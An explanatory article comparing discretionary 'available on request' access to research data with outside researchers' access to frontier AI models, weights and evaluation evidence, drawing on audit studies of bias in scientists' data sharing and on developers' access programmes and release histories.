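# Access on request: what bias in sharing research data suggests about access to frontier AI models and safety evidence

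## What does it mean for data or an AI model to be available on request?

Access on request means that the holder of data or an AI model decides, request by request, who may use it. It lies between open access, where anyone can download the material, and closed holdings, which outsiders never see. Many scientists publish a paper, keep the data themselves and offer to send it to readers who ask. Outside researchers who study frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also depend on requests, because a few companies build and run these models and hold most of the evidence about their safety.

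The gatekeeper is whoever decides on a request. For a dataset, this is usually the corresponding author, the member of the research team who answers questions about the paper. For a frontier model, it is the company that developed the model.

### A request for a dataset

The request starts from a data availability statement, the passage in a scientific paper where the authors tell readers where to find the data or how to ask for them. Journals increasingly require this statement, but they usually let authors write that the data are available "upon request" (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*). The phrase sets no deadline, and authors who promise to answer any "reasonable request" rarely say what counts as reasonable.

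Some people have good reasons to restrict access to data. Thorpe, Braukmann and Maineri (2025), in *Improving the Transparency of Data Access Conditions in the SSH Domain*, surveyed 45 people who work with restricted datasets, most of them in the Netherlands. Respondents most often cited privacy and data protection law, and many cited promises they had made to participants in consent forms. A few had contracts with third parties. Two wanted to use the data first or to be co-authors of any work others based on them.

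The reader then writes an email. Ibrahim and colleagues sent 16,000 such emails in the names of fictional PhD students, so their template is a reasonable example. The student gives a name, a country and a university, names the paper and the journal, mentions a journal article or a course project, and asks whether the professor would share the data. The student includes no research plan and doesn't say how they would store the data, so the professor learns very little about the intended use, and less about it than about the sender.

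What happens next happens in private. The author may send the files, pass the email to a colleague or leave it unopened. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the replies they received into three groups:

- In a positive reply, the author sent the data, explained how to get them or forwarded the email to someone who could help.
- In a conditional reply, the author wanted to know more about the purpose, asked for credentials, or wanted the student's supervisor to make the request.
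- In a negative reply, the author declined, had lost the data, or would share only in return for co-authorship or money. One author asked for $1,000 in cryptocurrency.

Most emails went unanswered, and the sender's name and university affected the odds of getting a reply. When there is no reply, an outsider can't tell whether a spam filter caught the email or the author chose to ignore it. Silence also makes it necessary to measure both the reply rate, which is the share of requests that get a substantive answer, and the grant rate, which is the share that get the thing requested.

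### A request to an AI company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs a researcher access programme. Outside researchers apply to such programmes for model use, credits or extra permissions. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits and lists the topics it wants to support, including the misuse of models and their robustness to unusual inputs. The credits pay for API access, which means that the researcher's own software sends text to the model and receives its answers, while the model stays on the developer's computers.

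Applicants open an account on an outside site and, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, describe a research question and how OpenAI's products would help answer it. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires them either to have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation or to apply as a nonprofit that does research. They must also work in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Reviewers assess applications once a quarter. They judge whether the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and check that the applicant and institution are genuine, to prevent fraud. Applicants receive the decision by email, and successful ones can expect their credits about four to six weeks after the review.

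The credits expire after a year, and researchers must still follow OpenAI's usage policy, even if they study the model's harmful behaviour. A researcher who moves to another university cannot take the credits with them and has to apply again.

Applicants to a company's access programme should at least get an answer, which many people who email a professor for data do not, but this has not always happened. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers without connections to a company might get no reply, or a rejection without a reason. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which don't show how often this happens.

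A successful applicant may also need approval from their own institution. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a US university that required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda had won a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team and asked the university whether the team could use it. Eighteen days later the only response was an automatic ticket, although the developer could count the workspace as access granted.

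Another, more basic difference between OpenAI's credits and a dataset is that the credits save the researcher money on models that are already on sale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells scientists that they can use Claude through its API as soon as they create an account, without contacting the company first. A company's discretion matters more when the researcher cannot pay, or when what they want is not for sale. Before Claude was a commercial product, for instance, outside researchers could study it only if Anthropic admitted them, which Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says it did "in select cases".

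### What there is to ask for

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. A researcher can examine the model's internal workings as it runs, retrain it, remove its safeguards to study how it behaves without them, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Other people with a copy can do these things too, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them to the public.

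With API access the developer keeps control and can log what the researcher does, limit it or end it. In return the researcher can study a leading commercial model whose weights the developer will not release, and needs no large computers to do so. How much an API reveals varies a good deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

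- Black-box access lets the researcher put questions to the model and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and the option of training the model further on the researcher's own data.
- White-box access opens the model's internal states in full, lets the researcher change them and allows much freer retraining.

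A developer can offer even white-box access through an API, which lets the researcher examine the weights as the model runs without holding a copy. The depth of access matters because prompting a model and reading its answers can test only a tiny part of what people might type. An evaluator with black-box access who finds no dangerous ability may not have tried the right prompt.

Evaluation data are the tests, transcripts and results that a developer uses to judge a model's safety. They let a researcher check the developer's reasoning, which isn't possible with only an API or a copy of the weights. When a company reports that its model did badly at a dangerous task, the model may lack the ability, or the company may have tested it poorly. Charnock and colleagues argue that an outsider could work out which from the full reports and transcripts, and could also tell whether the company had reported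 only results with the safeguards switched on. The transcripts might contain hazardous details, for example about particular pathogens, which gives developers a reason to redact them. Companies also hold records from after a model's release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists logs of user conversations and reports of safety incidents among the things that only the companies can see.

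Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. Anyone with an account can try it on a released model, but Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost their accounts without warning while doing so. Red-teamers therefore need the developer's permission, and sometimes a special version of the model. An early version lets them find faults before the model is released. A version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. When the developer runs or commissions the red-teaming, the transcripts become part of its evaluation data.

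### How a researcher comes to be chosen

In an open call, the holder announces what is on offer and who may apply. OpenAI's credits work this way, and so does a newer scheme, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which gives academics access to ChatGPT. Its applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published within the past three years in one of the listed fields. Meeting these criteria does not guarantee a place.

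A researcher can also write without waiting for a call for applications, choosing when to write and to whom. The dataset email is a request of this kind, since the paper contains a standing offer but no form, application round or closing date. AI companies have taken requests in much the same way. An older Anthropic help page asked alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, to email their institution, their role, their LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles, links to earlier work, and two or three sentences about their research plan. As with the dataset email, most of this is about the sender. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* now points to a named programme instead of that email address.

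The remaining arrangement is invitation, in which the company approaches the people it wants. Some companies, including OpenAI, have recruited outside red-teamers this way to test unreleased models.

The route to access determines what evidence is left for anyone looking for bias. An open call leaves a list of applicants and the decision on each. Unprompted requests are scattered across separate inboxes, and many go unanswered. Invitations produce no rejected applicants, because the people the company overlooked never asked.

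### Informal gatekeeping and published rules

Informal gatekeeping means deciding on requests without published criteria, deadlines, reasons or appeal. It is common among data holders. Many of the respondents to Thorpe and colleagues' survey said that one person decided, often by email and case by case. Nine of the 45 mentioned a committee. When asked whether students could use the data, 24 chose "It depends". That answer may reflect care over sensitive material, but a student reading the dataset's description cannot tell what access depends on.

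Under published rules, applicants know beforehand what the gatekeeper will consider and when, and rejected applicants can find out why and contest the decision. Few arrangements provide all of this. OpenAI's credit programme has criteria and a calendar, but it doesn't promise to give rejected applicants reasons, and the only appeal in its FAQ is for users whose accounts the company has suspended. Criteria such as "relevance" and "legitimacy" also leave reviewers a lot of discretion. Lavinda examined ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by AI developers, and found that nine had at least one explicit eligibility condition. Five admitted only certain types of institution.

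### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Bias can come from the gatekeeper's decisions or from the rules. Unequal treatment occurs when the gatekeeper decides equivalent requests differently because of who sent them. A rule that the gatekeeper applies to everyone in the same way can still have an unequal effect if requests from some groups succeed more often than requests from others.

Suppose a company receives 100 proposals from researchers in country A and 100 equally good ones from country B. It funds 45 from A and 30 from B. Those totals could have come about in two quite different ways.

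| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **Unequal treatment** | | |
| Applicants who meet the entry rules | 100 | 100 |
| Funded | 45 | 30 |
| Success rate among those who meet the rules | 45% | 30% |
| **Unequal effect** | | |
| Applicants who meet the entry rules | 90 | 60 |
| Funded | 45 | 30 |
| Success rate among those who meet the rules | 50% | 50% |

In the upper half of the table, every applicant is eligible and the reviewers favour country A. In the lower half, the company requires an affiliation with a research organisation, which fewer applicants from country B have. The reviewers then fund half of the eligible proposals from each country. If the company published only its totals, outsiders could not tell which had happened.

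An audit study can detect unequal treatment by sending matched requests that differ only in the sender's apparent identity and comparing the responses. It would miss the effect of the affiliation rule if both fictional senders had an affiliation. An unequal effect also does not prove that a rule is unfair. The affiliation rule may keep out fraudsters, and whether that justifies losing sound proposals from country B is a separate question.

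### The comparison

When scientists offer data on request or companies admit outside researchers, the holder decides who gets access, and the person asking has little means of compelling an answer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the infrastructure that outside evaluators depend on, found that none of the provider programmes it examined offers long-term access that renews automatically, so even researchers who have been granted access must keep asking the provider to renew it.

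When data or an AI model is available on request, the holder decides who gets access, so a bias found in data sharing may also exist in model access. This discretion makes bias possible but doesn't show that it occurs. A professor with a crowded inbox may know only a requester's name, while a company's review team has an application form, a legal department and a model that could cause harm if misused. Those differences might make the company's decisions fairer than the professor's, or might give the company more reasons to judge people by where they come from.

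## Do scientists share data more readily with some requesters than with others?

Requests for research data usually fail, whoever sends them. In *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) sought the data behind 52 recent psychology articles that all used the same test of attitudes. Hussey wrote to at least two co-authors of every article and allowed 60 days for an answer. Hussey received replies about 43 of the articles, and for 22 of them the authors said they could share the data. Only 14 datasets arrived, 27% of those requested. Authors who had promised data on request shared it for 3 of 18 articles, no more often than authors who had made no promise, who shared it for 8 of 31.

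Success rates vary between fields. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 publications that had offered it on request, and received usable data for 123 (6.9%). *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports requests for data from 130 trials, of which 4 provided it. Five of the 130 had offered data "upon request", and none of those five replied. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* reports that requests to 38 authors yielded 6 datasets. The highest rates are in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, for which Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021) requested the data behind papers in *Nature* and *Science*. By Hussey's count, they got data from about 40% of the authors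 they had never met.

Some of the obstacles Hussey ran into had nothing to do with the requester. Authors had retired, left academia or gone on maternity leave. One had accidentally wiped the laptop that held the data from several studies. Sixteen told Hussey to ask a colleague, but almost none could supply a working address. Some refusals are harder to believe. Four authors said they could not share for ethical reasons. Hussey offered to keep the data private and sign any agreement they wanted, but three then stopped replying or reported that the data were lost.

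Real requesters ask different authors for different data and word their requests differently, so comparing their success rates cannot isolate the effect of the requester's identity. Experimenters solve this problem by varying one feature of the request at a time and assigning the versions at random. For example, Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (2023), in *Care to share?*, randomly varied the wording of emails that asked 1,206 social scientists for their analysis code. Audit studies vary the sender rather than the wording.

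### Chinese and Anglo-Saxon names

Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023), in *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, ran an audit study in April and May 2022. They picked papers in *PNAS* and the *Nature* family of journals whose authors offered data on request, and wrote to each author as a student about to start a PhD. They varied four traits of the student:

- whether the name sounded Chinese or Anglo-Saxon
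- whether it was a man's or a woman's name
- whether the student's university was in China or the United States
- whether that university had high or lower status (Carnegie Mellon or Baylor in the United States, Zhejiang or Chongqing in China)

These traits allow 16 combinations. The team used 12, because it would have seemed implausible for a student with an Anglo-Saxon name to be starting a PhD in China during the pandemic. The team sent a reminder to authors who had not answered after a week and stopped collecting replies two weeks later. It then told all the authors about the experiment, and 78 withdrew. Excluding them and those whose emails bounced left 1,634 authors. Of these, 884 (54%) had replied and 226 (14%) had shared at least some data or said they were willing to.

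The 1,179 authors who opened the email were 7 percentage points less likely to reply to students with Chinese-sounding names. The data are reasonably compatible with a gap of 2 to 12 points (the 95% confidence interval). Including the authors who never opened the email made the gap smaller and less certain. Neither the student's gender nor the university's status had a detectable effect on replies. For students with Chinese-sounding names, whether the university was in China or the United States made no detectable difference either.

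Before collecting any data, Acciai and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses that authors would be less willing to share with students who had Chinese names, were women, or came from Chinese or lower-status universities. The results confirmed none of these hypotheses. The gap in replies is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would have been, because the team had registered willingness to share as its outcome and added the reply rate later. Researchers who look at more outcomes are more likely to find a difference by chance. But counting replies takes no judgement, whereas someone has to decide whether an evasive email expresses willingness.

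Acciai and colleagues found that male students with Chinese names were 10 percentage points less likely to get a reply than male students with Anglo-Saxon names, but they found no such disadvantage for women. This result also came from an exploratory analysis. They suggest that recipients distrusted Chinese men in particular, at a time when politicians and the press in the US and Europe were accusing China of stealing intellectual property. They cannot test this explanation with their data, but it is relevant to AI companies, which worry about the same kind of theft.

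### Requests for papers

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much larger experiment before sending the dataset emails described in the previous section. Between April and June 2025, they sent one request each to 18,000 authors, in which a fictional student asked for a copy of a paywalled article, which is easier to give than a dataset. The student was Karl Wagner from Germany, Oluwasen Adeyemi from Nigeria or Faisal Malik from Pakistan. He was studying at New York University, Louisiana State University or San Diego State University, which are far apart in the world rankings, and wanted the copy for a journal article or a class project. Each combination of name, university and purpose went to 1,000 authors.

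| Sender | Emails sent | Replies | Replies as a share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Wagner (Germany) | 6,000 | 764 | 14.8% |
| Oluwasen Adeyemi (Nigeria) | 6,000 | 520 | 11.4% |
| Faisal Malik (Pakistan) | 6,000 | 589 | 10.8% |

The percentages exclude emails that bounced. Adeyemi has fewer replies than Malik but a higher rate, so more of his emails must have bounced. Random assignment should have spread dead addresses evenly between the senders, so mail systems may have treated the three accounts differently. Wagner's rate is still the highest when bounced emails are included, at 12.7% of all emails sent, compared with 9.8% for Malik and 8.7% for Adeyemi.

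Neither the purpose of the request nor the university made a detectable difference. The recipient's region did, at least for one sender, Adeyemi, whose odds of a reply were more than three times as high when he wrote to someone at an African university.

### Requests for datasets

The dataset experiment ran in January and February 2026 and used two senders, James Whitfield from England and Kabelo Molefe from South Africa. Each claimed to study at one of four universities. Exeter and Cape Town rank at about 150 in the world, while Wolverhampton and the Free State rank below 1,000. This design separates the effects of the student's origin, the university's location and its ranking, which usually go together. The team also varied the purpose of the request, which was either a journal article or a course project. With two options for each of the four traits, there were 16 versions of the email,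 and each went to 1,000 authors.

| Trait | Reply rate | Reply rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and origin | Whitfield, 14.7% | Molefe, 12.1% | 2.6 points |
| Country of university | England, 14.4% | South Africa, 12.5% | 1.9 points |
| Rank of university | High, 14.5% | Low, 12.4% | 2.1 points |

The stated purpose had no detectable effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the emails they sent, but the numbers only fit the 13,503 emails that arrived. They received 1,813 replies, or 13.4% of the emails delivered and 11.3% of the 16,000 sent. The appendix's slightly incomplete breakdown (1,632 replies to 12,839 emails) gives 14.2% for Whitfield and 11.2% for Molefe, but neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

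The appendix also makes it possible to combine the sender's name with the country of the university:

| | University in England | University in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| James Whitfield | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| Kabelo Molefe | 11.5% | 10.9% |

Whitfield lost more than three points by studying in South Africa, while Molefe gained less than one by studying in England. If this pattern is real, studying at an English university does little to help a student whom recipients see as foreign. But the pattern may be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

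### What "22% lower odds" means

After adjusting for the recipient's field and seniority, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that Molefe's odds of a reply were 22% lower than Whitfield's. This sounds like a much larger gap than the one in the table, because odds are not the same as probabilities. The odds of a reply are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one:

- Whitfield's reply rate of 14.7% corresponds to odds of 0.147 ÷ 0.853, or about 0.172.
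- Odds 22% lower are 0.172 × 0.78, or about 0.134.
- Odds of 0.134 correspond to a reply rate of 0.134 ÷ 1.134, or about 11.8%.

The adjusted gap is therefore 2.9 percentage points, close to the 2.6 points in the raw figures. Molefe has to send about 121 emails to get as many replies as Whitfield gets from 100.

The same reduction in odds can mean a larger or smaller gap in reply rates, depending on how common replies are. *Audit experiment exposes challenges and possible bias in scientific data sharing*, a short account of the experiment with Chinese names, puts the disadvantage at 33% lower odds. The gap in that experiment was 7 percentage points, because three-quarters of the authors who opened the email replied.

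Much of the remaining difference between the two experiments arises because the 7 points refer only to people who opened the email, while the 2.6 points refer to everyone who received it. In the appendix of Ibrahim and colleagues, Whitfield got replies from 29% of the people who opened his emails and Molefe from 21%, a gap of about 8 points. This comparison needs care because recipients chose which emails to open, and those who opened Molefe's may differ from those who opened Whitfield's. The open rates do count against the possibility that Molefe got fewer replies because of spam filters, since 53% of recipients opened Molefe's emails and 49% opened Whitfield's.

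### An earlier version with a different conclusion

In the version of their study released in September 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues describe another dataset experiment, from which they concluded that the requester's university mattered more than the name. In August and September 2024, they sent 11,840 requests in the names of Wagner, Adeyemi and Malik. Wagner, Adeyemi and half of Malik's emails claimed the sender was about to start at New York University, while the other half of Malik's emails gave the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan. The reply rates were 10.8% for Wagner, 10.1% for Adeyemi, 9.6% for Malik in New York and 7.6% for Malik in Lahore. Only the gap between New York and Lahore was too large to attribute to chance.

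The experiment gave little support for the conclusion about institutions. Lahore differs from New York in both rank and country, so either could explain why Malik received fewer replies when writing from Lahore. The finding on names was also uncertain. With 2,960 emails per sender, the gap of 1.2 points between Wagner and Malik in New York had a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so the true disadvantage could have been as large as the one the team measured in 2026. The later experiment used 8,000 emails for each name and varied rank and country separately. Name, country and rank each affected replies by similar amounts.

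### Does prestige matter?

Acciai and colleagues found no effect of university status, while Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about two percentage points for datasets. The two results are compatible, because Acciai and colleagues' experiment, with 1,634 people, was too small to reliably detect a two-point gap. If half of those people heard from a student at a prestigious university and half from a student elsewhere, and about 54% replied, chance alone would often push the two reply rates several points apart. Only a gap of about five points or more would be statistically significant, and a true gap of two points would produce a significant result about one time in eight. In Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the threshold was just over one point.

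Acciai and colleagues calculated beforehand that their sample was large enough to detect what statisticians call a "small" effect, which for an outcome as rare as sharing data means a gap of around 10 percentage points. Their experiment could therefore have missed a smaller gap. An earlier experiment by Krawczyk and Reuben, which compared economists' responses to requests from Columbia University and the University of Warsaw, had only 200 participants and also found almost no difference. An audit of AI companies would have even more trouble detecting small gaps, because there are far fewer companies than professors.

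Scientists in the study by Acciai and colleagues were, if anything, more willing to share data with a student at Baylor than with one at Carnegie Mellon. The difference was 5 points, with a confidence interval from 1 point in Carnegie Mellon's favour to 11 points in Baylor's, so it may well be chance. Acciai and colleagues suggest another explanation, that scientists see a student at a leading university as a potential competitor. If they are right, prestige can make a requester look both more trustworthy and more threatening.

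The null result for paper requests is more informative than it might seem, because the groups were large. Out of 6,000 emails per university, students at New York University got 634 replies, those at Louisiana State 656 and those at San Diego State 583. Any advantage of New York over San Diego is therefore likely to be small, and Louisiana State got the most replies despite ranking hundreds of places below New York.

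### Replies and data

Two studies that asked scientists for data got positive replies to almost the same share of their requests, but the results differ widely as shares of the replies received. Ibrahim and colleagues classed 94.5% of the replies to their dataset requests as positive, while in the experiment by Acciai and colleagues, only about a quarter of the replies came from authors who shared data or were willing to.

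| | Acciai and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues (datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 1,634 | 13,503 |
| Replies | 884 (54%) | 1,813 (13%) |
| Positive replies, as a share of replies | 26% | 94.5% |
| Positive replies, as a share of requests | 14% | 13% |

The difference is in how people responded when they were not going to share. Most people emailed by Ibrahim and colleagues did not reply. Acciai and colleagues sent a reminder and waited a total of three weeks, which probably drew replies from people who would otherwise not have answered. The 2026 experiment had no reminder, and authors who received the last emails had only a week to respond. In the data of Tedersoo and colleagues, half of the authors who eventually shared took more than 15 days. A longer wait would have raised the reply rates, but it would have changed the gap between senders only if recipients take longer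 to answer some senders than others.

The share of requests that ended with usable data is probably lower than the reported 13% and 14%. Acciai and colleagues counted willingness to share as well as actual sharing. Ibrahim and colleagues counted forwarded emails as positive replies, but Hussey's experience with colleagues who had no working address suggests that forwarding often produces no data. Hussey also never received data for 8 of the 22 articles whose authors said they could share it. Nobody has measured whether promises to some requesters are broken more often than promises to others.

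In both experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, some senders got more replies than others, but what the replies said hardly differed. Authors who answered a request for a paper attached it 89% of the time, with little variation between senders. For datasets, between 91% and 97% of replies were positive for every version of the email listed in the appendix. The team concludes that bias enters when people decide whether to respond. Acciai and colleagues similarly suggest that recipients make a quick, unreflective judgement about whether to engage with a stranger.

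Alternatively, recipients may have considered the request, decided against it and seen no reason to say so. In that case, most scientists refuse by not replying, and the replies look equally friendly because those who would have written unfriendly ones didn't answer. Under either explanation, anyone who studies only the requests that received an answer will miss most of the unequal treatment.

### Taste and calculation

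Economists distinguish two motives for treating people differently. In taste-based discrimination, the gatekeeper would rather not deal with members of a group and is willing to lose something to avoid them. In statistical discrimination, the gatekeeper uses group membership to guess at something hard to observe, such as a stranger's competence or honesty. A professor who dislikes African students and deletes Molefe's email is engaging in taste-based discrimination. A professor with no such dislike may also delete it, assuming that an unknown student from South Africa is unlikely to finish the project. Both professors treat Molefe unequally, and he gets no data from either.

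Better information about the requester should reduce statistical discrimination, at least where the gatekeeper's assumption is wrong, but it will do little about discrimination that comes from dislike.

Ibrahim and colleagues designed their emails partly to tell the motives apart. Every email named the sender's university, which should have closed the gap if recipients treated a foreign name as a sign of a weak university, but the gap remained. Recipients also didn't prefer students writing a journal article to students doing coursework, as they should have if they mainly wanted citations. The team thinks these results rule out prestige and self-interest as reasons for the racial gap in responses to requests for papers.

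That doesn't show that the gap was a matter of taste. Recipients could have held other beliefs that the emails didn't correct, such as that the message was a scam or that the sender would misuse the data. All the emails came from Gmail accounts, so recipients had only the student's word for the university affiliation. Someone who thinks fraud is more likely when an email comes from Nigeria is discriminating statistically, and would not be reassured by "New York University" in the signature. Adeyemi's friendlier reception at African universities doesn't help distinguish taste from belief, since recipients there might have felt more sympathy for him or found his story easier to believe.

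Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the requester's university mattered for datasets, but not for papers, because sharing data takes more work and carries more risk. Sending a PDF takes a minute and is hardly risky at all. Sharing data may take hours, and the author may have to protect the people described in it or worry about how a stranger will use the data. With more at stake and little information about the requester, authors treat affiliation as a sign that the requester can be trusted. If they are right, affiliation should matter even more for something more dangerous than a dataset, such as the weights of a frontier model.

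The evidence for this suggestion is thin so far. The team pointed out in support that about 10% of the replies to its 2024 dataset requests included questions about the student's credentials, but in the 2026 experiment only about 2% of replies included conditions of any kind. The two kinds of request also involved different universities. All three in the paper experiment were American, and a professor may consider San Diego State an ordinary place to study whatever its rank. A proper test would need the same students from the same universities to request things that differ in risk.

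### What a name signals

Audit studies use names because every email contains one. But a name can suggest several things at once, including ethnicity, nationality, social class and how long a family has lived in a country. To narrow this down, Acciai and colleagues combined first names and surnames from lists of Olympic athletes and checked the surnames against the US census, in which 97% of people called Xing identify as Asian. They added Chinese characters to the Chinese students' signatures, and an English name in brackets, as in "Yadan (Cecilia) Xing", so that recipients could tell men from women. To limit the influence of social class as far as possible, they presented all the students as future PhD candidates.

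By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues made the signal as strong as they could. Their students stated their country of origin and had AI-generated profile photographs. Recipients were therefore unlikely to miss the signal, but the gap between Whitfield and Molefe reflects their combined response to name, nationality and skin colour. We cannot tell from the experiment how recipients would have treated a Black student from Manchester or a white student from Johannesburg.

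Whitfield and Molefe also each represent an entire group with a single name and photograph, so anything unusual about that name or face can affect the result. The experiment with Chinese names had the same weakness, with one name for each combination of ethnicity and gender. The general finding is more credible because two teams, using different names and nationalities, repeatedly saw the Western European or Anglo-Saxon sender do best, though some of the individual gaps were too small to be conclusive.

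The email may also have affected the results. A few recipients later told Acciai and colleagues that they had hesitated because the request was so general. A real student would often explain the project and perhaps mention a supervisor the recipient knows. These details could narrow the gap by giving recipients something besides the requester's name to judge, or widen it if students at well-connected universities can mention better-known supervisors.

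### Researchers who really asked

All the fictional senders were PhD students or about to start a PhD, and recipients might treat a professor or an industry scientist differently. Ibrahim and colleagues have some evidence on more senior people from a survey of 376 researchers, a third of them full professors, in 76 countries. They divided respondents into a Global North (Europe, North America and five richer countries elsewhere) and a Global South (Latin America, Africa and most of Asia). Among those who had requested data described in a paper as available on request, 34% in the North and 15% in the South said they received the data more than half the time.

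This gap is far wider than any in the experiments, but there are good reasons not to treat it as a measure of bias. The team invited 66,000 people and fewer than one in a hundred took part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The comparison includes 90 people in the North and 80 in the South, who were recalling requests to different authors for different data. Researchers in the North may also know more of the authors personally.

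Citations also suggest unequal access. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million citations to papers with data availability statements, using a language model to help identify those in which the citing authors had used the data. When the data were available only on request, the odds of such use were about 44% lower. For citing authors in the Global South, they were lower by roughly another 12%. Some of those researchers may have asked and received no reply, while others may never have asked because they expected none. Audit studies count only requests that are sent, so they cannot detect data use lost because researchers never asked.

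In the survey, 17% of respondents in the Global South and 8% in the North said that difficulty getting data had made them change the topic of a student's thesis. The team also conducted 13 interviews, mostly with researchers at universities in the South. A computer science professor in Cameroon, whom they had interviewed for the 2025 version, estimated that about one in ten of his data requests got a reply. Those who replied often asked what he wanted the data for or hinted that they wanted to be co-authors. He had recently had to find a master's student a new topic because the data for the original one never came.

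## Can outside researchers obtain frontier model weights by asking?

Outside researchers cannot get the weights of the strongest closed models. As of late 2026, there is no public record of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google giving a leading model's weights to an outside researcher who asked for them. Their researcher access programmes let researchers use a model but do not give them a copy. Some cloud companies run closed models on their own computers, as Amazon does with Claude, but they are business partners that sell access.

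The best-documented exception is a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes how an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, and that two other weapons laboratories would share it. Scientists there use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The arrangement came from a partnership between OpenAI and the government, mainly to use the model rather than examine it, so an independent safety researcher could not expect the same access.

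Government testing institutes get more access to frontier models than most outsiders do, but apparently not copies of the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) gives the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as examples of deeper access, along with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models. It describes outsiders' access to the inside of models as "highly limited" overall and dependent on the developer's discretion.

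A government can also interrupt that access. According to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that relays British and American reports, the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the UK institute their new models. It argued that the US should be the first to test American systems. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the White House had reversed its decision.

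### When developers took requests

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only the smallest of four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest one to produce spam and fake news. It released the others in order of size over the next nine months. Bucknall and Trager (2023) write in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that this staged release drew attention to how developers should deploy their models.

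Before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it shared the model with selected partners under a non-commercial agreement. In August 2019 it named four: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Their projects included studies of whether readers fell for machine-written disinformation and how extremists might misuse the model. All four partners were American, but OpenAI didn't publish a list of everyone who had asked, so outsiders can't tell whether it turned down equally good partners elsewhere. That month, two researchers from Brown University published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves.

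OpenAI released the weights of the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an API, at first with a waiting list, and has kept the weights of its leading models private ever since. In 2025 it published separate open-weight models, called gpt-oss, which anyone can download without asking.

Meta's approach was closer to that of scientists who offer data on request. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta required an application for the largest. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's researchers hoped outsiders would help make such models more robust and less biased.

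In February 2023 Meta used almost the same criteria for LLaMA, a family of smaller but more capable models. Meta said it would decide "on a case-by-case basis" and admit academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. The licence ruled out commercial use. These criteria describe applicants rather than projects, and could disadvantage capable researchers without an affiliation, who had no obvious way to qualify. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests, but gave no breakdown by country or institution.

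Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, and on 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the files, so anyone it had rejected could now use an unauthorised copy. Screening by affiliation offers weak protection against this kind of leak, because a single recipient can pass the files on.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use, instead of moving to an API as OpenAI had. Applicants still filled in a form, but they no longer needed to be researchers.

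### How a gated download works

Llama 2 is an example of a gated download, in which the developer publishes the weights but requires users to fill in a form before downloading them. Many developers do this through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The user logs in, agrees to share their username and email address with the developer, fills in any extra fields and accepts the licence. The developer can choose automatic approval, which unlocks the files as soon as the user submits the form, or manual approval, which lets the developer accept or reject each person.

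For Llama 3.1, released in 2024, Meta asked applicants for their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and recorded the location of their internet connection. It didn't ask what they planned to do with the model, whereas even the short emails in the dataset experiments mentioned a planned use for the data.

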